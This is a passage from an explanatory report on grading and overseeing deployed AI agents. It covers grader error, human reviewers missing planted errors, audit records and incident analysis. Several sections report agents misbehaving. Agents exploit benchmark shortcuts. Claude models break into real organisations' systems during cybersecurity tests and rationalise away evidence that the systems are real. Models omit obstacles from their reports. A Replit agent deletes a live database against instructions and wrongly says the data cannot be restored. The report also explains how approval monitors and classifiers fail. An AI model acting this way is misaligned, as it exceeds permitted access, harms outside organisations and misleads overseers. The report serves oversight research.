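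Two models can agree with each other more than either agrees with people. In Dong's audit, the two models had a kappa of 0.71 across all 150 runs. On the 104 runs that people also reviewed, the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59 with each other, and each model's kappa with each group was between 0.19 and 0.32. Those runs included every disagreement between the models, so the low figures overstate how much models and people disagree in ordinary cases. Even so, agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy. The two models also found fewer cases of rejected good work without screenshots (8 and 6) than with them (14 and 10).

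Once a deployer knows how often a grader errs, it can correct the measured success rate:

$$g = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

For the example above, this gives $(0.62 - 0.20)/0.70 = 60\%$. But if the shop estimated the two error rates from 50 good and 50 bad outputs, the corrected figure would be uncertain by about ±10 percentage points, even if the 62% were exact. The correction also does not change individual verdicts, so it does not help the customers whose refunds the grader wrongly approved or rejected.

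A grader can also leave a case undecided. Dong's reviewers marked five runs as unclear, and Song's contracts allow a verdict of "indeterminate". Epoch AI's reviews of whole benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October, can also end without a verdict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* carries the verdict "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart report that one of the other benchmarks in a batch later that month was verified, three were flawed and four lacked the information needed for a verdict.

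An "indeterminate" verdict lets graders report missing evidence, but it also lets the deployer inflate the success rate. If 70 of 100 runs pass, 20 fail and 10 are indeterminate, the success rate is 78% when the deployer leaves out the indeterminate runs and 70% when it counts them as failures. The deployer should choose the rule before the test and publish all three counts. None of these studies measures whether adding the verdict makes graders more accurate.

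Finally, experts can review a sample of the verdicts. The sample has to include passes as well as failures, since each group hides a different mistake. Suppose a grader passes 620 of 1,000 runs. The shop's supervisor reads 50 passes and finds 6 that are wrong, then reads 50 failures and finds 8 that should have passed. The estimated number of good runs is

$$620 \times 0.88 + 380 \times 0.16 \approx 606,$$

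or about 61%, with a margin of roughly 7 points. For the same 100 readings, this is more precise than the correction above, and it needs no separate collection of known good and bad outputs.

Peng and colleagues used experts both to improve a grading program and to check it. Certified specialists first reviewed 30 decisions, and their comments led to changes such as accepting a statistical method that the program had wrongly treated as an error. After the researchers stopped changing the rules, the specialists reviewed 60 new decisions. The second review needed new decisions because a grader will naturally agree with the examples used to correct it.

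The specialists and the program also graded different things. Some tasks contained a measurement that should have made the agent stop. The program counted any forbidden calculation in the trace as an error, and by that standard agents decided correctly at only 19% of these points. The specialists read the final reports of 11 of the 13 agents and estimated that 47% of such decisions led to a report that relied on invalid evidence. An agent can run a forbidden calculation and then leave it out of its report, so a deployer has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

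Expert reviewers also miss faults: three engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's later audit found about 82 faulty ones. For the refund agent, the supervisor's time is best spent reviewing a random sample of the program's verdicts and everything marked indeterminate.

### Agents that work towards the test

A grader that scores honest work accurately can still fail once agents find a shortcut. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks for such shortcuts. They call a score misleading only if the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a file of answers but does not use it, the score stands.

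In one task, the agent had to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best solution known, which uses 60 comparisons, is public. The agent wrote it out without any sign of searching for a design and received full marks. It broke no rule, and a deployer who just needed a sorting network would be satisfied. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the agent can design one.

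Shao and colleagues found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of traces from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific questions, and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, the set that contains the sorting problem. In selected pairs of runs, scores with the shortcut were 0.45 to 1.00 higher than scores without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the pairs were selected, these differences show how much a shortcut can add to a score but do not estimate how inflated benchmark scores are on average. A language model made the initial judgements, although software then checked that the evidence it cited existed.

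Declaring the success criteria in a task contract in advance helps honest work, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found, but it also tells the agent what the grader will check. The shop can reduce this conflict by publishing the rules and keeping the test cases private. The agent may know that the payment must equal the item's price, but not which orders the shop will use to test this. The agent must also be unable to change the evidence. The ledger is a good source because the payment service writes it, whereas "identity checked" in the agent's final message is weak evidence.

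Private test cases become less reliable with reuse, even if the agent never sees them. If the shop's engineers adjust the prompt until the agent passes the same 59 old requests, they have fitted the prompt to those requests, and the 59 passes are no longer evidence of a 95% success rate on other requests. The shop needs a fresh sample of requests for the final test before release.

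## Whether human checkpoints catch errors

The refund contract sends the cases that software cannot settle to the shift supervisor. This protects the shop only if the supervisor notices when a proposed decision is wrong. In recent experiments, people who checked an agent's work missed many errors, often while feeling confident.

### Approval, review and monitoring

A person can approve an agent's actions at a checkpoint, monitor the agent and stop it while it runs, or review the work after it has finished.

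Approval can prevent irreversible harm, but each request takes the reviewer's time and delays the customer. Staff can review actions afterwards, when the shop is quiet, and check only a sample, but this helps only if the shop can still correct the mistake or learn from it. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single action shows, such as forty small refunds to one address in an hour.

Whoever monitors an agent also needs the authority to act, because noticing a problem is not enough to fix it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and roll back pending actions. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent or a tool flagged something wrong, but no response removed the error.

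A contract can assign each action to a type of check by asking whether the shop can undo it, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone would otherwise notice. For the refund agent, the answers might be:

| Action | Human check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | None | It changes nothing, and the trace records it. |
| Refund within the 50-dollar limit | Review of a random sample the next day | The gate has already checked the evidence, and the possible loss is small. |
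| Refund above the limit | Approval before payment | The shop may never recover the money. |
| Refusal | Review of a larger sample | The payment gate never sees refusals, but the shop can still pay later. |
| All refunds together | Monitoring, with power to suspend payments | Each refund may follow the rules while the total is abnormal. |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read and search files without a check. It may also edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits in the version history. Most other actions, such as running system commands, go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the user authorised them. The user has to step in after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

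### Errors in step-by-step logs

Many agents show users a log of each step, on the assumption that seeing the steps lets users find mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this assumption in three studies of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

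In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could read its log, look at screenshots, change its plan or take over the browser. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

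In the second study, participants judged finished runs using one of three summaries, and could still consult the full log. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still reach a wrong answer, for example by misreading a price.

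For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
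| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help anyone find more errors, based on counts of detected wrong answers calculated from the study's published averages. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary log.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, measured in standard deviations. The effect was 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time taken to detect an error and 0.85 for confidence in a wrong answer. With only 12 participants, the 95% interval for detection time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for confidence in a wrong answer runs from 0.01 to 1.88. One possible cause of the misplaced confidence is that the interface repeated the agent's own claims. If the log wrongly listed a requirement as met, the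 participant saw a green tick beside it.

### Silent defects in code

People who check code can run it, which should give them better evidence than a log. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect, in the last two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

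One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the defect at once, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant's checking got:

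| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. The largest drop-off was between checking at all and making a relevant check. Many participants reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. This suggests a contract should tell the reviewer what to examine. The shop could ask its supervisor to compare the delivery date with the courier's record, which is more likely to expose an error than asking the supervisor to click "approve".

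The 39% rate is specific to these defects, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Skill probably matters too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Feedback may help reviewers. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their average confidence hardly changed. They had also practised more by then, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

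A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Approval fatigue

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code asked users to approve each command that might do harm. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

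To test whether people pay attention to approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

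This is measured evidence that attention declines as requests accumulate. But fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fewer requests alone would not have made them good reviewers.

Anthropic published the result in support of its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer protecting a real customer database might read more carefully. The classifier did worse on 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

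Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people think more about a request when it covers the whole task. A rejected plan is not necessarily faulty, though, since the user may just have changed their mind.

### Human oversight in deployed agents

Human checkpoints are common in practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 case studies and on practitioners' survey answers, collected between July and October 2025, about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

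The survey's summary also states that 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and they could select several methods, so 74% is the share that used human evaluation at all, whether or not it was their main method. 52% also used a language model as a judge. In some case studies, the judging model sent low-confidence results to experts, who also checked a random sample of the rest.

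These figures describe what careful teams did in 2025, when agents were less capable. Pan and colleagues drew many respondents from their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. The survey did not measure how many errors the human reviewers caught.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were designed to pass the supplied tests, so this shortcut would have missed all of them.

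Developers seem to move from approval to monitoring as they gain experience. An Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share is more than 40% among users with 750 sessions, and that interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Interruptions may have risen partly because developers who approve every step can object when asked, while those who have switched approvals off have to interrupt. The figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented any harm.

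In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, 11 developers said they preferred to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was a subtle bug that passes review.

### When escalating fewer cases is safer

More checkpoints can let more errors through if each one receives less attention. Suppose the refund agent handles 200 requests a day and gets 10 of them wrong. The supervisor catches 90% of errors when reviewing 20 requests a day, but only 40% when reviewing 200. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

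| Requests sent to the supervisor | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 chosen by a good risk filter | 8 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 chosen at random | 1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

Reviewing fewer requests helps only if the filter is good. If a share $s$ of the errors is among the 20 selected requests, the supervisor catches $0.9s$ of all errors, compared with 0.4 under full review. The smaller number is safer when

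$$0.9s > 0.4, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 44\%.$$

The filter therefore has to put at least 44% of the errors in the 10% of requests it escalates. The shop can check this by reviewing a random sample of the requests the filter let through. It could instead hire nine more supervisors. If each of the ten reviewed 20 requests, they would catch 9 of the 10 errors, so the argument for escalating fewer requests depends on a shortage of reviewers.

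Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores the same argument in a simulation. A language model, together with some fixed rules, scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\big),$$

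where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
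| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating all actions was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of them. Turan states that this follows from the assumed decline in attention and that no human data went into the curve. The test actions were also unusual, since two-thirds of them were dangerous by Turan's labels. Deployers should therefore not copy the 64% escalation rate.

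Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers' attention declines, but contradicts the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. It did not test how the number of approval requests affects the total harm that gets through, so the claim that escalating less makes a system safer still rests on modelling.

### Fewer checkpoints and loss of skill

Cutting the number of checkpoints may eventually make people worse at catching errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and is therefore less prepared to step in when it fails. A person who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skill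 to check the agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to add pauses at important points and to design interfaces that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They ask deployers to train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and give them work that preserves their skills. The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation or from studies of writing and chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether their remedies improve oversight of agents.

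Supporters of fewer checkpoints also object to constant approval requests, so the two positions agree on more than the title suggests. They differ over what the reviewer should do between requests. If an organization only reduces the number of requests, its reviewer may pay closer attention at first but become less capable over time.

Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some decisions for people. Each week, the supervisor in the shop could decide ten ordinary refund requests before seeing the agent's answers, because people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This would keep the supervisor in practice and give the shop an independent check on the agent.

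The remaining checkpoints should come early enough to catch errors before later steps build on them. In 37 of the failed runs studied by Wang and colleagues, the error arose while the system was setting up the task or choosing a plan or next action. The median gap between an error and its visible result was 67% of the run. A person who reviews the plan could catch some of these errors. But the reviewer cannot tell from a plan that the agent will later misread a delivery date, so the shop still needs to check the outcome.

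### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A deployer can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by planting errors among ordinary cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests and also suggest using old cases, for which experts first establish the right answer with plenty of time. The deployer then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under a normal workload.

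A supervisor who expects a planted error every morning will read more carefully than usual, so the planted cases should be rare and arrive at different times of day. They should include both obvious errors and convincing ones, such as a correct-looking refund based on the wrong delivery date. Approving a planted case must have no real effect. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the request changed, so no dangerous command could run. The shop also has to count the correct proposals the supervisor refuses, because a supervisor who refuses everything catches every planted error.

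Suppose the supervisor reviews 400 cases in a month, including 20 with planted errors, and catches 18 of the 20. The catch rate is 90%, but a sample of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If the supervisor also found 36 real errors that month, the shop can estimate the total number of real errors as

$$\frac{36}{0.90} = 40,$$

which means that about 4 got past the supervisor. At the ends of the interval, the number missed would be about 15 or about 1. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The shop can make that more likely by copying mistakes that it has found in earlier audits.

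The results should also determine how much work each reviewer receives. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each level of risk and tracking the time spent per case, how long cases have been waiting and the share of planted errors caught. When the load exceeds the limit, the deployer should slow the agent down, pause less important work or add reviewers. If the supervisor's catch rate falls from 90% to 60% in the week before Christmas, the shop can hold refunds above 50 dollars until the next day.

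## What incident reports and audit records can establish

Suppose a customer complains in March that the refund agent was wrong to reject her January request as too late. The shop has since adopted a new contract version and a newer model, and nobody remembers the case. The stored trace shows that the order database returned a delivery date of 2 December. The customer wrote on 12 January, 41 days later, so the agent applied the 30-day rule correctly. But her courier's card shows that the kettle arrived on 20 December, so the shop owed her the refund and the fault is in the order database. If the shop had kept only the agent's message, it could not tell whether the agent had misread the date or the database had supplied the wrong one.

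### What a record has to contain

Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, says the first question in any contested deal is who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened. To answer it, the shop needs to know both which system was running that day and what it did. Song uses a separate manifest for each. A release manifest lists the exact versions of the components that the deployer put into service together, such as the contract, the prompt, the model, the tool definitions and the grading rubric. A run manifest links a single run to its release manifest and to its inputs, tool results, gate decisions and trace. A model change forced by the provider counts as a new release, even though the deployer has changed no code.

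For the refund agent, the record would need at least the following:

| Part of the record | What the shop stores | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Version number and the owner's approval | Which rules applied that day |
| Release | Versions of the model, prompt, tools, gate rules and grader | Whether anything had changed since the last test |
| Inputs | The customer's message and the full text passed to the model | What the agent had to work with |
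| Calls and results | Every lookup and payment, with its arguments, time, status and returned value | Whether the agent checked the evidence, and what it found |
| Gate decisions | Every proposed action, including the blocked ones | Whether the limits held |
| Approval | Who decided, when, and exactly what was on the screen | What the supervisor agreed to |
| Verdict | The result for each rule, the grader that issued it and any later correction | Whether the shop judged the run a success, and why |

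Approvals are easy to record badly. For example, an entry that reads "approved, 14:02" does not show whether the supervisor knew that a ledger lookup had failed. Song requires an approval to apply only to the item and scope displayed, and forbids the interface from showing more certainty than the underlying system has.

Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings. He would require a proper record once an agent spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises a customer, and he recommends building that record before the first complaint.

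### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

A deployer who lacks such a record may ask the agent what happened, but the answer is another output of the same model and can leave things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If the refund agent leaves a failed ledger lookup out of its final message, the message looks like one written after a complete check. The trace still contains the failure because the software that carries out the calls writes the trace.

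An agent's own account can mislead an investigator, as Anthropic found in 2026. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the three incidents then known and attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, concluding that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and that it should not have made strong claims about their beliefs based only on what they wrote.

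The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read.

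An agent's account can mislead software too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Investigators can still learn from such reasoning. Anthropic gives more weight to it, and to the model's answers to follow-up questions, than to its newer methods, which it finds harder to interpret. The shop could use the refund agent's explanation to decide where to look in the trace, then rely on the trace to establish what happened.

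### Replaying a trace and rerunning the agent

Engineers use "replay" to mean either checking a stored trace again or running the agent again, and the two answer different questions. To check a trace, software applies the contract's rules to the recorded events without calling the model, as ContrAgent's developers did with recorded runs. This check can establish whether the refund agent looked up the delivery date before it refused the refund.

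Rerunning the agent shows what it would do now. Engineers do this to test a repair, usually with recorded tool results so that no real payment goes out. Song warns against supplying these results in their original order. If the repaired agent reads the ledger before the order database, it receives the order record in response to its ledger query, and the test fails even if the repair works. Song's test software instead matches each call to a recording using the call's arguments and the state of the session. But there is no recording for a call that the agent never made in the original run, such as a query to the courier's tracking service.

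A successful rerun does not show that the agent handled the original request correctly. If an agent gets a request wrong 5% of the time, one rerun will probably succeed, and twenty reruns have a 36% chance of showing no error ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). An investigator can repeat the original decision only if inference is reproducible and the original context and seed are available.

Rerunning an incident many times can help to find its causes. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts, after editing the models' context. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's permitted scope was the last thing in its context, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

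In one incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped the attack. In July, Anthropic cited this as one reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in that transcript, the attack continued in most runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. The reruns are limited evidence because a Claude model simulated some of the tool results, and the model being tested may have been continuing misbehaviour already in the transcripts.

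### Signed receipts

A trace is useful in a dispute only if both sides believe nobody has altered it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that issues a signed receipt for each action an agent proposes. AgentBound compares the action with three sets of rules: the permissions delegated to the agent, the owner's own policy, and the receiving site's description of what the action does and whether it can be reversed. Each comparison yields "permit", "review" or "deny", and AgentBound applies the strictest result.

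For the 80-dollar kettle, the agent's payment credentials might permit the refund while the shop's policy requires a review, so the receipt would say "review" and list human approval as an obligation. The receipt holds the action, the version of each set of rules, the three judgements and the outcome. Two digital signatures then protect it:

1. The agent's software signs the receipt with a private key.
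2. AgentBound signs the receipt, the first signature and the final decision together, so a later change to any of them makes the signature invalid.

An outside auditor can check both signatures with the matching public keys. The receipt also contains a hash of the owner's policy, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that the shop has handed over the policy in force that day, and then recompute the decision. This check doesn't involve the model, so the model's non-determinism doesn't affect the result.

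Kaul and colleagues assume that the signing keys are safe, that no action can bypass AgentBound, and that receipts go into a ledger that accepts additions but no changes. The shop's customer has reason to question all three, because a shop that holds both keys and runs its own ledger could rewrite a receipt and sign it again. The design protects her better if someone else keeps the ledger.

A genuine receipt shows that the rules permitted a payment, but not whether the money went out, because AgentBound creates the receipt when it finishes evaluating the proposal. The auditor needs the payment service's records to confirm the payment, and comparing them with the receipts also exposes payments without receipts. A receipt based on the wrong delivery date would still pass every check, because a signature does not make an input true. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound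 but have published no results from it.

### Sorting every production run

Complaints reveal only some of the agent's mistakes to the shop, since a customer who receives too much money has no reason to complain. This is another reason to compare every production run with the contract, as Song does. Software matches each trace to a scenario by contract reference, trigger, outcome and tools called, with similarity of wording as a secondary criterion.

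Song sorts runs into five classes and puts each run in the most severe class that fits. If the refund agent reveals an order before checking the customer's identity, the run counts as a prohibited action under rule R03, even if the ledger shows that the agent then paid the right amount. Song leaves a run unassessed when the evidence is insufficient.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how such sorting works at a large scale and how it can fail. An agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, in which Anthropic found the fourth incident in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and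 no others of similar severity. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the transcripts, including those of runs that nobody had thought suspicious.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was nine days into building a database of business contacts with Replit's coding agent, according to RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*. Lemkin wrote in public posts that the agent then deleted the live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent wrote that it had panicked, an explanation that engineers cannot use. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function.

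Lemkin's instruction set a hard rule with a checkpoint, but no gate enforced it. The agent had working access to the live database, so the prohibition held only as long as the model followed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The evidence for the main facts is good because the customer and the supplier agreed on them despite their opposing interests.

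### The 47,000-dollar loop

The runaway loop that opens Ye and Tan's paper is much less well documented. They cite a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups, credited to T. Kusireddy. Goryachev's article on handoffs between agents describes the Tech Startups piece as a report of Kusireddy's own account. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarises the same story as the experience of a company called GetOnStack and notes that the account also promotes GetOnStack's product, a platform with built-in cost limits. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* repeats it in the first person with the same figures. All of these probably go back to one account by people with something to sell, so the retellings don't corroborate it.

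The figures do not add up either. The weekly bills were 127, 891, 6,240 and 18,400 dollars, which comes to 25,658, more than 21,000 dollars short of the reported total. According to ZenML, the team stopped the agents in the fourth week, so later weeks would not explain the gap. There may have been other charges, but neither ZenML nor Data Party THU reproduces an invoice or a log.

The mechanism is still believable. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and they went on like this for eleven days. The contract lacked an execution bound, and nobody was watching the cost. Ye and Tan's own survey of eight agent frameworks found that all of them offered limits on iterations and time, so a team could have set one without buying a new platform. The limit would have to cover the whole exchange, because a limit on each agent's reply resets with every message.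 The story supports the claim that two agents can get stuck in this way, but its 47,000-dollar figure can't serve as a measurement.

### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

In Anthropic's four incidents, the boundary stated in the prompts did not exist. An outside partner had built the tests, and neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. In one case the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

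Several parts of a task contract were missing. The prompt stated a limit on internet access, but nobody had verified that the network enforced it. No prompt stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems, so a working way to abstain was also missing.

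Anthropic suggested in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Later reruns with Mythos 5 make that less certain, because a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. A rule stated at the start might work differently, however. Anthropic believes that isolating the machines from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

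These reports are first-hand and unusually detailed, and Anthropic revised its verdict to one less favorable to its models. But they still come from a company investigating itself. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to transcripts and staff.

### The Medicare breach and late notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

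The refund contract has the same gap that this delay exposed. It sends difficult cases to a supervisor inside the shop, but it doesn't say who outside the shop must be told about a serious failure, or by when. The shop could add a rule that if the agent exposes a customer's data, the shop will tell that customer within three days of finding out.

Such a deadline covers only part of the delay, because someone first has to discover the incident. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, but the earliest incident dated from April. In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into the technology company Hugging Face. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat. Each incident record therefore needs to show when the incident happened, when the deployer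 discovered it and when the deployer told those affected. Without the discovery date, nobody can tell whether the deployer was slow to discover the incident or to disclose it.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show which control was missing, but measuring how often the failure happens would require a count of all the failures and all the successful runs. Many failures never become public. SaaStr reported four incidents with its own agents in a single week, including one in which an agent gave away free tickets in an experiment it had started by itself. SaaStr settled most of them with the vendors, and few companies would have written about them. Victims may also be unaware of an incident. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

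Published counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches for incidents. A deployer that keeps no traces will miss incidents that traces would have revealed, so a longer list may reflect better searching rather than worse agents.

Even a count with a denominator can mislead. Anthropic's July report covers six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the larger number includes every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in most of them the model may never have faced the same situation. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates do not carry over directly to the real world either, because the models said they believed, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation.

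A case also does not prove that the missing control would have led to a good result. A limit on messages would have ended the $47,000 loop, but the research might still have been unfinished.

A deployer that grades all of its agent's runs can estimate how often the agent takes a prohibited action. If 1,000 graded runs contain no prohibited action, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, under the same assumptions as for a clean test record and provided that the grader would have recognised such an action.

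## Who answers when an agent fails: theory and law

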